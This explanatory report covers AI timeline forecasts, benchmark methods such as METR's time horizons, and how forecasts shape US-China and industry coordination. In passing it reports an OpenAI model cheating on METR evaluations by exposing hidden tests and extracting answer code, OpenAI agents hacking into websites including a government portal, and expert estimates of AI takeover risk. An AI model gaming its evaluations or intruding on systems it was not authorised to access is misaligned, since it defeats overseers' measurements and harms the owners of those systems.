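# How forecasts of AI development timelines affect coordination among AI developers and states

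## What is an AI timeline, and what could rivals coordinate on?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as doing all the work of AI researchers. Companies and governments care about these forecasts because the date affects almost all their other plans, especially how they treat their rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete to build the most capable systems, and the United States and China each want to lead. Many of the people involved also think that hurrying could end badly for everyone. Whether the rivals hold back together or race out of fear of one another depends partly on how soon they expect the milestone.

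In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) describe the prize as a first-mover advantage that includes new markets, strategic leverage, military strength and influence over technical standards. They weigh this against the dangers of haste, which include AI that nobody controls, misuse to make weapons of mass destruction, and instability between great powers. They also note that states, firms and researchers are in overlapping races, each with their own incentives.

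### One median, two forecasts

In conversation, a timeline is usually a single year. A careful forecast is a probability distribution, which gives a probability for each possible date. The year people quote is most often the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. The median doesn't show how widely the other possible dates are spread, and that spread may matter more to someone deciding what to do this year. Suppose two forecasters, Ruth and Omar, both give a median of five years from now.

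| Chance that the milestone arrives within | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2% | 25% |
| 5 years | 50% | 50% |
| 10 years | 99% | 65% |
| 20 years | over 99% | 80% |

Ruth and Omar give the same median, but their forecasts differ in ways that matter for coordination. Suppose that two governments need two years to negotiate an agreement and set up inspections. Ruth's forecast gives a 2% chance that the milestone arrives before they finish, while Omar's gives 25%. Omar also gives a 20% chance that the milestone takes more than twenty years or never arrives, so an agreement designed for a short emergency might have to last a generation.

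The single most likely year can differ from the median. If Omar puts 15% on the second year and less on every other year, his most likely year is the second, although his median is the fifth. This distinction has already caused public confusion. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*, the group built the scenario around 2027 as the most likely year, yet its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, later wrote that the team's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". Both statements can be true, but a reader who took 2027 for the group's median and then heard Kokotajlo say "around 2030" would overestimate how far he had changed his mind.

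### Naming the milestone

The milestone people mention most is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work that people do. Definitions differ, however. Abraham and colleagues define it as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic and military relevance. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, use the term more strictly to mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which they also call "top-expert-dominating AI". A system that did most office jobs about as well as an average employee might meet Abraham and colleagues' definition but would fail the stricter one.

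The AI Futures Project therefore also forecasts narrower milestones, which it defines by what a company would rather give up. An automated coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's earlier "superhuman coder" milestone, from AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, instead required an AI to do coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer, so forecast dates for the two milestones are not interchangeable.

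AI research involves deciding which experiments are worth running as well as coding, and a superhuman AI researcher can do both. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Superintelligence comes later, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasters often treat this last stage as a separate question. For example, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses "timelines" for the time until an automated coder or superhuman AI researcher and "takeoff" for the time from there to superintelligence.

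CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House now uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general. A "super intelligence" dialogue between Washington and Beijing is therefore a dialogue about AI, and its title isn't evidence that either government expects superintelligence in the forecasters' sense.

An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence argues that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Its example is the automation of AI research, which it divides into three milestones. At "adequacy", AIs could just barely keep making progress if all the humans vanished. At "parity", losing the AIs would slow progress more than losing the humans would. At "supremacy", the work would go faster without humans. The essay's guesses are a couple of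 years to adequacy, another couple to parity, and up to one more to supremacy. Someone with these beliefs could therefore report "about two years" or "about five" until AI automates AI research, depending on which milestone they mean.

Timelines can also differ in the event they forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the time until somebody develops a system with given capabilities, the time until that system has some effect in the physical world, and the time until a "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The point of no return is arguably the real deadline for negotiators, but it is also the hardest of the three to observe, so most forecasts concern capabilities instead.

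### Naming the assumptions

A forecast also rests on assumptions about what people will do. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This forecast is conditional, so it applies only if no such slowdown happens. To use invented numbers again, suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival by the end of next year if nobody slows down and 10% if the leading developers do. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that they will, her overall probability is 0.7 × 60% plus 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. An investor might want the 45%, but developers deciding whether to slow down need the 60% and the 10%. The difference between those two reflects how much slowing down would delay arrival, whereas the 45% already includes a guess about what the developers will decide.

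Forecasts also depend on the assumptions in their method. Many models extrapolate the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR found that changing a single assumption about how that trend curves could move the AI Futures Project's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. A forecast year is therefore hard to interpret without the milestone, condition and method behind it.

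### What rivals could agree on

*Collective action on artificial intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) defines collective action as the actions of two or more agents that in some way combine to achieve a result. This definition covers everything from a telephone line between rivals to a global ban, and the available options span nearly that whole range.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue, which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help if one country mistook an AI agent's intrusion for a deliberate attack by the other. OpenAI had acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety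 talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche said that if such agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not deliberate. The same article quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who said the announcement left open whether the text defines an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel.

Rivals could also share tests. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November meeting that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. Exchanging methods is a modest step; exchanging results would reveal more, and agreeing on which results bar a release would bind both sides. Rivals could also agree on rules for using AI. Bessent said after the meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions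 that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Unlike these measures, pacing requires developers to build more slowly. It means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, with a pause as the extreme case. Companies could agree on pacing among themselves, or governments could require it domestically or by treaty. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement after it. The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

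The hotline and the treaty differ largely in what each side risks if the other cheats. A government gains little by ignoring a hotline, but it may gain the lead by secretly continuing to train during a pause. A pause therefore needs verification, a way for each party to check that the other is keeping the agreement. Verification takes time to develop, and whether there is enough time depends on AI timelines.

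### Why restraint can fail even when both sides want it

In game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for the players.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a bad equilibrium. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both kept silent. The online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives a version with nuclear weapons. Building them costs a country 1, and a country that builds alone can take 2 from its rival. If both build, there is a standoff and each is down the 1 it spent. When its rival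 holds back, a country gains 1 by building and nothing by holding back too. When its rival builds, the country loses 1 by building and 2 by holding back. Building is better by 1 in either case, so both countries build and end up at minus 1, when they could have stayed at zero. A promise to refrain does not help by itself, because each would gain by breaking it.

Now suppose that both countries have the weapons and must decide whether to use them. The essay assumes that each can retaliate after an attack, but that striking first weakens the retaliation. If both hold back, neither loses anything. A country that attacks a rival that would have held back loses 2 to retaliation, so a country that expects restraint does best to hold back too. If it expects an attack, it does best to strike as well, because it loses 4 by striking and 5 by holding back. Theorists call this kind of coordination game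 a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. It has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual attack, and both sides prefer restraint.

The choice between them depends on how confident each country is that its rival will hold back. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice whenever a country puts the chance of its rival doing the same above one in three. If a country that held back lost 8 instead of 5 when its rival struck, that chance would have to be above two in three. The more a country stands to lose by being the only one to hold back, the more it must trust its rival, even when both want the same outcome.

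Abraham and colleagues and *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* model the AI race in similar ways, although their titles suggest that they disagree about which game it is. In both models, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if the players think the danger is small relative to the prize, and a coordination game if they think it is large enough. The papers disagree about how dangerous AI is, or at least how dangerous decision-makers believe it to be. Even in a coordination game, each side needs assurance that the other will cooperate, which is hard to get. Abraham and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing would need both verification and common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each knows the risks, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

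### Where a forecast comes in

A forecast can affect coordination in three ways. Most obviously, it gives an estimate of how much time is left. A hotline may be worth having whatever the date, but a treaty that takes years to negotiate is of little use if the milestone is months away. Since nobody knows the date, Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it stakes everything on 2027 and has no fallback if events take longer.

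Forecasts also shape what each side expects of the other. In all the games that Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country will want to accelerate if it believes its rival will. A forecast of an early date can therefore influence Beijing even if Beijing does not believe it, as long as Beijing thinks that Washington does and will race accordingly. The forecast can have this effect even if it is wrong.

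Finally, people's reactions to a forecast can change when the predicted milestone arrives. Lifland and colleagues published their November forecast with a call to pause. If developers paused, the superhuman AI researcher would arrive later than 2027, but the delay would not count against the forecast, which assumed that nobody would deliberately slow down. A defence ministry could read the same forecast, decide it had a year to catch up, and spend money that brings the milestone closer.

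## Why does uneven progress make timelines hard to forecast?

AI systems outdo experts at some kinds of work and fail at others that most people would call easier, so no single measure shows how far off a milestone is. In the Google DeepMind paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call such systems "jagged". In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner traces the term to a study that Ethan Mollick co-wrote. One of her examples is an AI agent that ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff. It told one customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie, sometimes gave customers a made-up payment address, and sold metal objects at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost.

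AI research itself shows the same unevenness. A November 2026 update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that, without help, coding agents at the company finish 79% of research tasks that involve monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involve launching one, and 25% of those that involve writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A superhuman AI researcher would have to do all of this work, and how close AI seems to that point depends on which tasks a forecaster looks at.

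### Benchmarks favour what a program can mark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. To test many models cheaply, benchmark makers favour tasks that a program can mark, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. These tasks are also the easiest for developers to train models on. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, so the method works best when each attempt can be marked quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article from MIT Technology Review, credits this method with the gains in coding and mathematics. The method is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

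Benchmarks with more realistic tasks may still not predict automation well. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers a wide range of tasks from real jobs, and hundreds of experts worked on it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) praises how GDPval was built but calls using complex benchmarks to predict automation fundamentally flawed, comparing it to searching under a streetlight.

METR tried to cover some of the missing work in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some other capabilities kept improving exponentially. Designing good evaluations is part of AI research,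 so the first result bears directly on the milestones, although it depends on the judgement of one organisation's staff.

Benchmarks also become saturated once the best models solve nearly every task. A flat score could then mean that progress has stopped or just that no hard questions remain. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found an early sign of this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. As scores neared the maximum, the questions that models got wrong were no longer the ones that take people longest.

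### How METR turns passes and failures into hours

A time horizon has no fixed ceiling, unlike a percentage score, because tasks can always be longer. The AI Futures Project has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

METR introduced the time horizon metric in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR first timed people with relevant expertise on each task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists three sources of tasks: small computer operations, software engineering problems, and machine learning research engineering. By 2026 the suite had about 230 tasks from around 80 families, and each model typically attempted each task eight times, according to a summary by the site 4o4-ai. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

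METR then fits a curve to each model's results, on the assumption that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In its simplest form, the curve is

success probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. If the task is as long as the horizon, the logarithm is zero and the probability of success is one half. METR gives an average β of roughly 0.6 for its software tasks, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

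The same curve gives the 80% horizon. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one. With a β of 0.6, a task has to be about 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon to reach those odds, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth as long. A model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would complete tasks of about 3.2 hours four times out of five.

If the curve kept its shape, that model's horizon would be about half an hour at 95% success and five minutes at 99%. Nobody has confirmed this. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that there is no data at 95% or 99%. How much his objection matters depends on the work. A researcher who can check a result in a minute can use an agent that fails half the time, but a company that wants to run without its engineers probably can't.

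METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon are closer to the time a task would take a new hire or a remote contractor, who knows little about the project. An experienced employee might do the same task much faster, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day of that employee's work.

### Each field has its own trend

In 2025 METR estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks to see whether other fields followed the software trend. In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR found no field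 in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. For some video benchmarks it couldn't estimate a meaningful horizon, because longer videos were hardly any harder.

The levels in that study are now old, but they show two ways a weak skill can delay a milestone. First, the skill may start behind and improve at the same rate as the others. A fifty-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling the skill reaches the required level a little under two years late. Second, the skill may also improve more slowly, which can make the delay much longer. Seven doublings take 28 months at four months each, but nearly twelve years at Tesla's rate of one every 20 months.

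METR concluded that the date of automation will likely depend on the last skills to be automated. It had few benchmarks with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether the weakest skills would catch up or stall. The software trend is therefore an incomplete guide even to AI research, which also needs judgement about what to build and test.

### Few long tasks, and a dispute about cheating

Even within software, measurements are least certain for the best models. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The note acknowledges that it is unclear whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after its predecessor, with an estimate of about 12 hours and an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*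 (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR has far fewer very long tasks than short ones and more often has to guess how long the long ones would take a person.

In January, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought that forecast was much too conservative, although she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

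Timelines are even harder to forecast when a model cheats on tests of its abilities. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

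Under its standard rule, METR counts these attempts as failures, which gave Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these numbers robust. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the choice of scoring rule can shift the estimate by about a year and a half of progress.

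Estimates of how fast AI time horizons are growing may be more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler does not rule out that METR had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

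### From 16 hours to a working year

Suppose the best model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the length of the longest tasks in METR's original suite. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, so the horizon must double about seven times to reach a working year. METR (2026) published three estimates of the doubling time with its updated suite in January: 89 days using data since 2024, 131 days since 2023, and 196 days for the full series since 2019. At these rates, seven doublings take about 1.7, 2.5 or 3.7 years.

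The choice of target can change the forecast date as much as the rate of progress does. The table adds two stricter targets, using the β of 0.6 to convert from 50% to 80% success.

| Doubling time | One working year at 50% success | One working year at 80% success | Three working years at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 131 days | 2.5 years | 3.3 years | 3.9 years |
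| 196 days | 3.7 years | 5.0 years | 5.8 years |

Forecasters do change these targets. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the table, that change brings the date forward by five to ten months. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. New measurements informed the second change, but the first was largely a judgement about what the milestone requires.

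The forecast also depends on the starting horizon. With a doubling time of 131 days, a forecast that starts at Sol's 11.3 hours reaches a horizon of one working year in about 2.7 years, and one that starts at 270 hours gets there in about one year. None of these calculations shows that a system with a one-year horizon could replace a company's engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists among the method's "huge weaknesses" that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

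### The slowest part of the job

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, nine for coding and one for deciding what the results mean. If AI makes the coding instantaneous, the project still takes a week. It goes ten times as fast, and no further improvement in coding can make it any faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by

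1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If AI makes the coding ten times as fast instead of instantaneous, the project takes 1.9 weeks, a speed-up of about 5.3 times. If AI can do 99% of the project instantaneously, the maximum speed-up rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. Automating the last few percent of the work can therefore matter as much as automating the first 90%. A forecaster who watches the average score on research tasks might see steady improvement for years and then be surprised by how quickly research accelerates once AI can do the remaining tasks.

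Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they may not. If writing code takes almost no effort, researchers can try ten ideas where they once chose one carefully, and so replace some judgement with experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's researchers were running more experiments with the help of agents. OpenAI still expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

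The automated coder milestone requires a company to prefer AI to all its software engineers. OpenAI's November survey comes closer to measuring this than any benchmark does. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that the company asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Giving up 40% of headcount is well short of the milestone, but it is a large sacrifice for tools that still fail at most of the longer tasks. Staff also told OpenAI that people had come up with most of the key ideas behind its recent models.

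### When AI speeds up AI research

The extrapolation above assumes a constant doubling time. If AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more, each doubling may take less time than the one before. For example, if the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, seven doublings take 1.9 years instead of 2.5. If each later one takes 10% longer than the last because research gets harder, they take 3.4 years.

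These three futures look almost the same at the start. The second doubling takes 118, 131 or 144 days, and with confidence intervals as wide as METR's, nobody could tell which future they were in. The differences become obvious only later, when there is less time to respond. Mowshowitz likewise argues that small changes in the acceleration of any exponential trend can lead to dramatically different dates.

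AI progress appears to have sped up, but there is less agreement about why. METR's November report on Anthropic put recent progress at about twice its earlier pace and attributed most of the gain to AI, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarised a study that found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports a finding by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic. Spending can't keep growing faster forever, and the boost from a new training method may fade, but if AI's own contribution is the main cause, the acceleration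 could reinforce itself.

Lifland and colleagues have tried to forecast this process more directly, from how much AI speeds up coding. In their simple model, the speed-up minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The speed-up minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

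This method depends heavily on the present speed-up, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff estimated a speed-up of about 4 in an internal survey. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. With his other numbers unchanged, a speed-up of 4 gives 13 months and 1.04 gives 44 months. Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that this method, the time-horizon method and a third based on company revenue gave similar dates. But the same three people chose the inputs for all the methods, so the agreement is less reassuring than it would be from independent teams.

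### Benchmarks against real work

In November 2026 Naam compared the benchmark trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. METR had no reliable recent measurements of the strongest models, so he used a common method of estimating their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Among the models METR had tested, about five points on the index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year therefore implies a doubling about every 130 days.

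Naam found that the longest real tasks AI agents could complete with 80% success were about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's, and the original *AI 2027* scenario was over 100 times too high. He also argued that the gap was widening, because the task length OpenAI's agents could handle at that success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than either the benchmark trend or the scenario had predicted.

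Part of the gap is expected. METR's times are for people new to a project, and Naam accepts an estimate that an expert in the field could be as much as ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave a gap of three or four times. Naam's choice of 80% success also makes the gap look larger than it would at 50%. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks estimated to take two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours, roughly eight times Naam's 80% figure. On METR's curve, the 50% horizon is only about five times the 80% horizon. Compared with METR's tasks, real work seems to include more short tasks that AI fails at for reasons unrelated to length.

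Naam's claim about speed is harder to assess. Between March and October, success at OpenAI rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. With METR's average β, those increases imply roughly two doublings of the time horizon in seven months, or one every three to four months, which is about as fast as the benchmark trend. Naam looked at a shorter period and a higher success rate, so both findings could be right if agents are improving quickly on long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones. According to iXBT, OpenAI also warned that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, so neither calculation cleanly measures the models' improvement.

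Timelines depend heavily on whether the gap is constant or growing. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which at 131 days each would delay a milestone by 1.8 years. If the gap keeps growing, benchmarks will become increasingly misleading, and the delay could be much longer. METR had already raised this question in its 2025 comparison of fields but could not answer it.

*AI 2027* anticipated some of Naam's criticism, and he credits it with warning that benchmark times and real working times might differ. In August, before his essay, Lifland and colleagues compared the scenario with events and concluded that progress was about 70% to 90% as fast as predicted. That assessment may be consistent with Naam's hundredfold gap, because the two comparisons measure different things and a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings on an exponential trend.

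More data from inside the companies would help settle the argument, but not all of them publish it. OpenAI has released success rates by month, and Google has released them for a single period. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report, so outsiders have less evidence for judging how fast one of the leading developers is moving.

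## How far apart are today's forecasts, and how often do they change?

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Six months earlier, the median expert on a large forecasting panel had forecast AGI for 2050. The two milestones differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of more than twenty years. The project's own forecast had also shortened since August, when even the member who expected such a system soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

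### The spread in late 2026

Most of the shortest forecasts followed a METR report on Anthropic, published on 5 November. Mowshowitz thinks the AI Futures Project overreacted slightly to it, though he too expects shorter timelines than most people do. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency, gave three lectures that month, which he and Wiblin have published. He warned of a high risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. He compared the chance to a coin flip if developers built AI in the quickest and easiest way they could, but hoped the real probability was much lower because they would not do so. He also said no quantitative model supports a number for this risk, and any figure is somebody's subjective opinion.

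Larger groups expect AGI later. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has one question about "weakly general AI" and a stricter one about the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys both a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events). It published the dates they forecast in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

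| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Later if developers pace or pause |
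| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | High risk within three years, some within 6–12 months | Realistic policy responses |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
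| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as for the experts | Median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

### How much of the gap is definition?

The two Metaculus questions give a rough idea of how much the definition of "general" AI can affect a forecast. In the same month, forecasters on the site gave dates four years apart for two kinds of "general" AI.

The Institute's experts expect their milestone more than two decades later than the AI Futures Project expects its own, and definitions can't explain the gap. The experts' milestone requires AI to beat 90% of professionals, while the AI Futures Project's requires it to beat the best, so the experts' milestone should, if anything, come first. Some of the gap may exist because the survey preceded METR's report, and because the Institute counts AGI as having arrived only when most panellists agree that it has.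 The AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody slows down. But these differences would account for twenty years only if the experts expected a very long pause, so most of the gap is probably real disagreement.

The experts' median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. They therefore gave roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by 2050. Without that assumption, their median would be later, which widens the gap further.

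Forecasters who work in the same office and use the same definition and model can also disagree. In August, Lifland and colleagues each forecast when an automated coder would arrive if developers went as fast as technically feasible.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
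| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasts were close on how soon the milestone could come but differed by forty years on how long it might take. Someone planning for an emergency in 2027 could use any of them, but someone designing a treaty would need to know which to believe.

Much of the wider disagreement is about whether AI's help with AI research will become self-reinforcing. Mother Jones summarises the sceptics' case: recent gains came with huge investments of money and computing power that may not continue, gains on simulated tests can be hard to find in real-world data, and better AI researchers might not be enough to set off runaway progress. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real research tasks is part of that case. METR's report is the most direct evidence on the other side.

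### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Four METR researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on computing power, headcount and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times as fast. Progress that took four years at the old pace would take two years at twice that pace, about three years at 1.3 times and 16 months at three times.

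The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the company's models gained points 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7, and METR attributed the difference to newer, unreleased Anthropic models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

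METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI now accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, although other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Staff said that AI mostly helped them with their research and rarely contributed anything important on its own. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for an earlier model, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* recounts. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not translate directly into faster progress for the company.

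The estimate depends on the baseline. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, a return to normal would look like acceleration. METR lists this as one reason its estimate might be too high, and Naam argues that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record came from catching up with its rivals. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

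OpenAI's data also suggest a smaller acceleration. iXBT reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the whole field since late 2024. That is 17% faster. But the two periods overlap, so the comparison would understate any recent acceleration.

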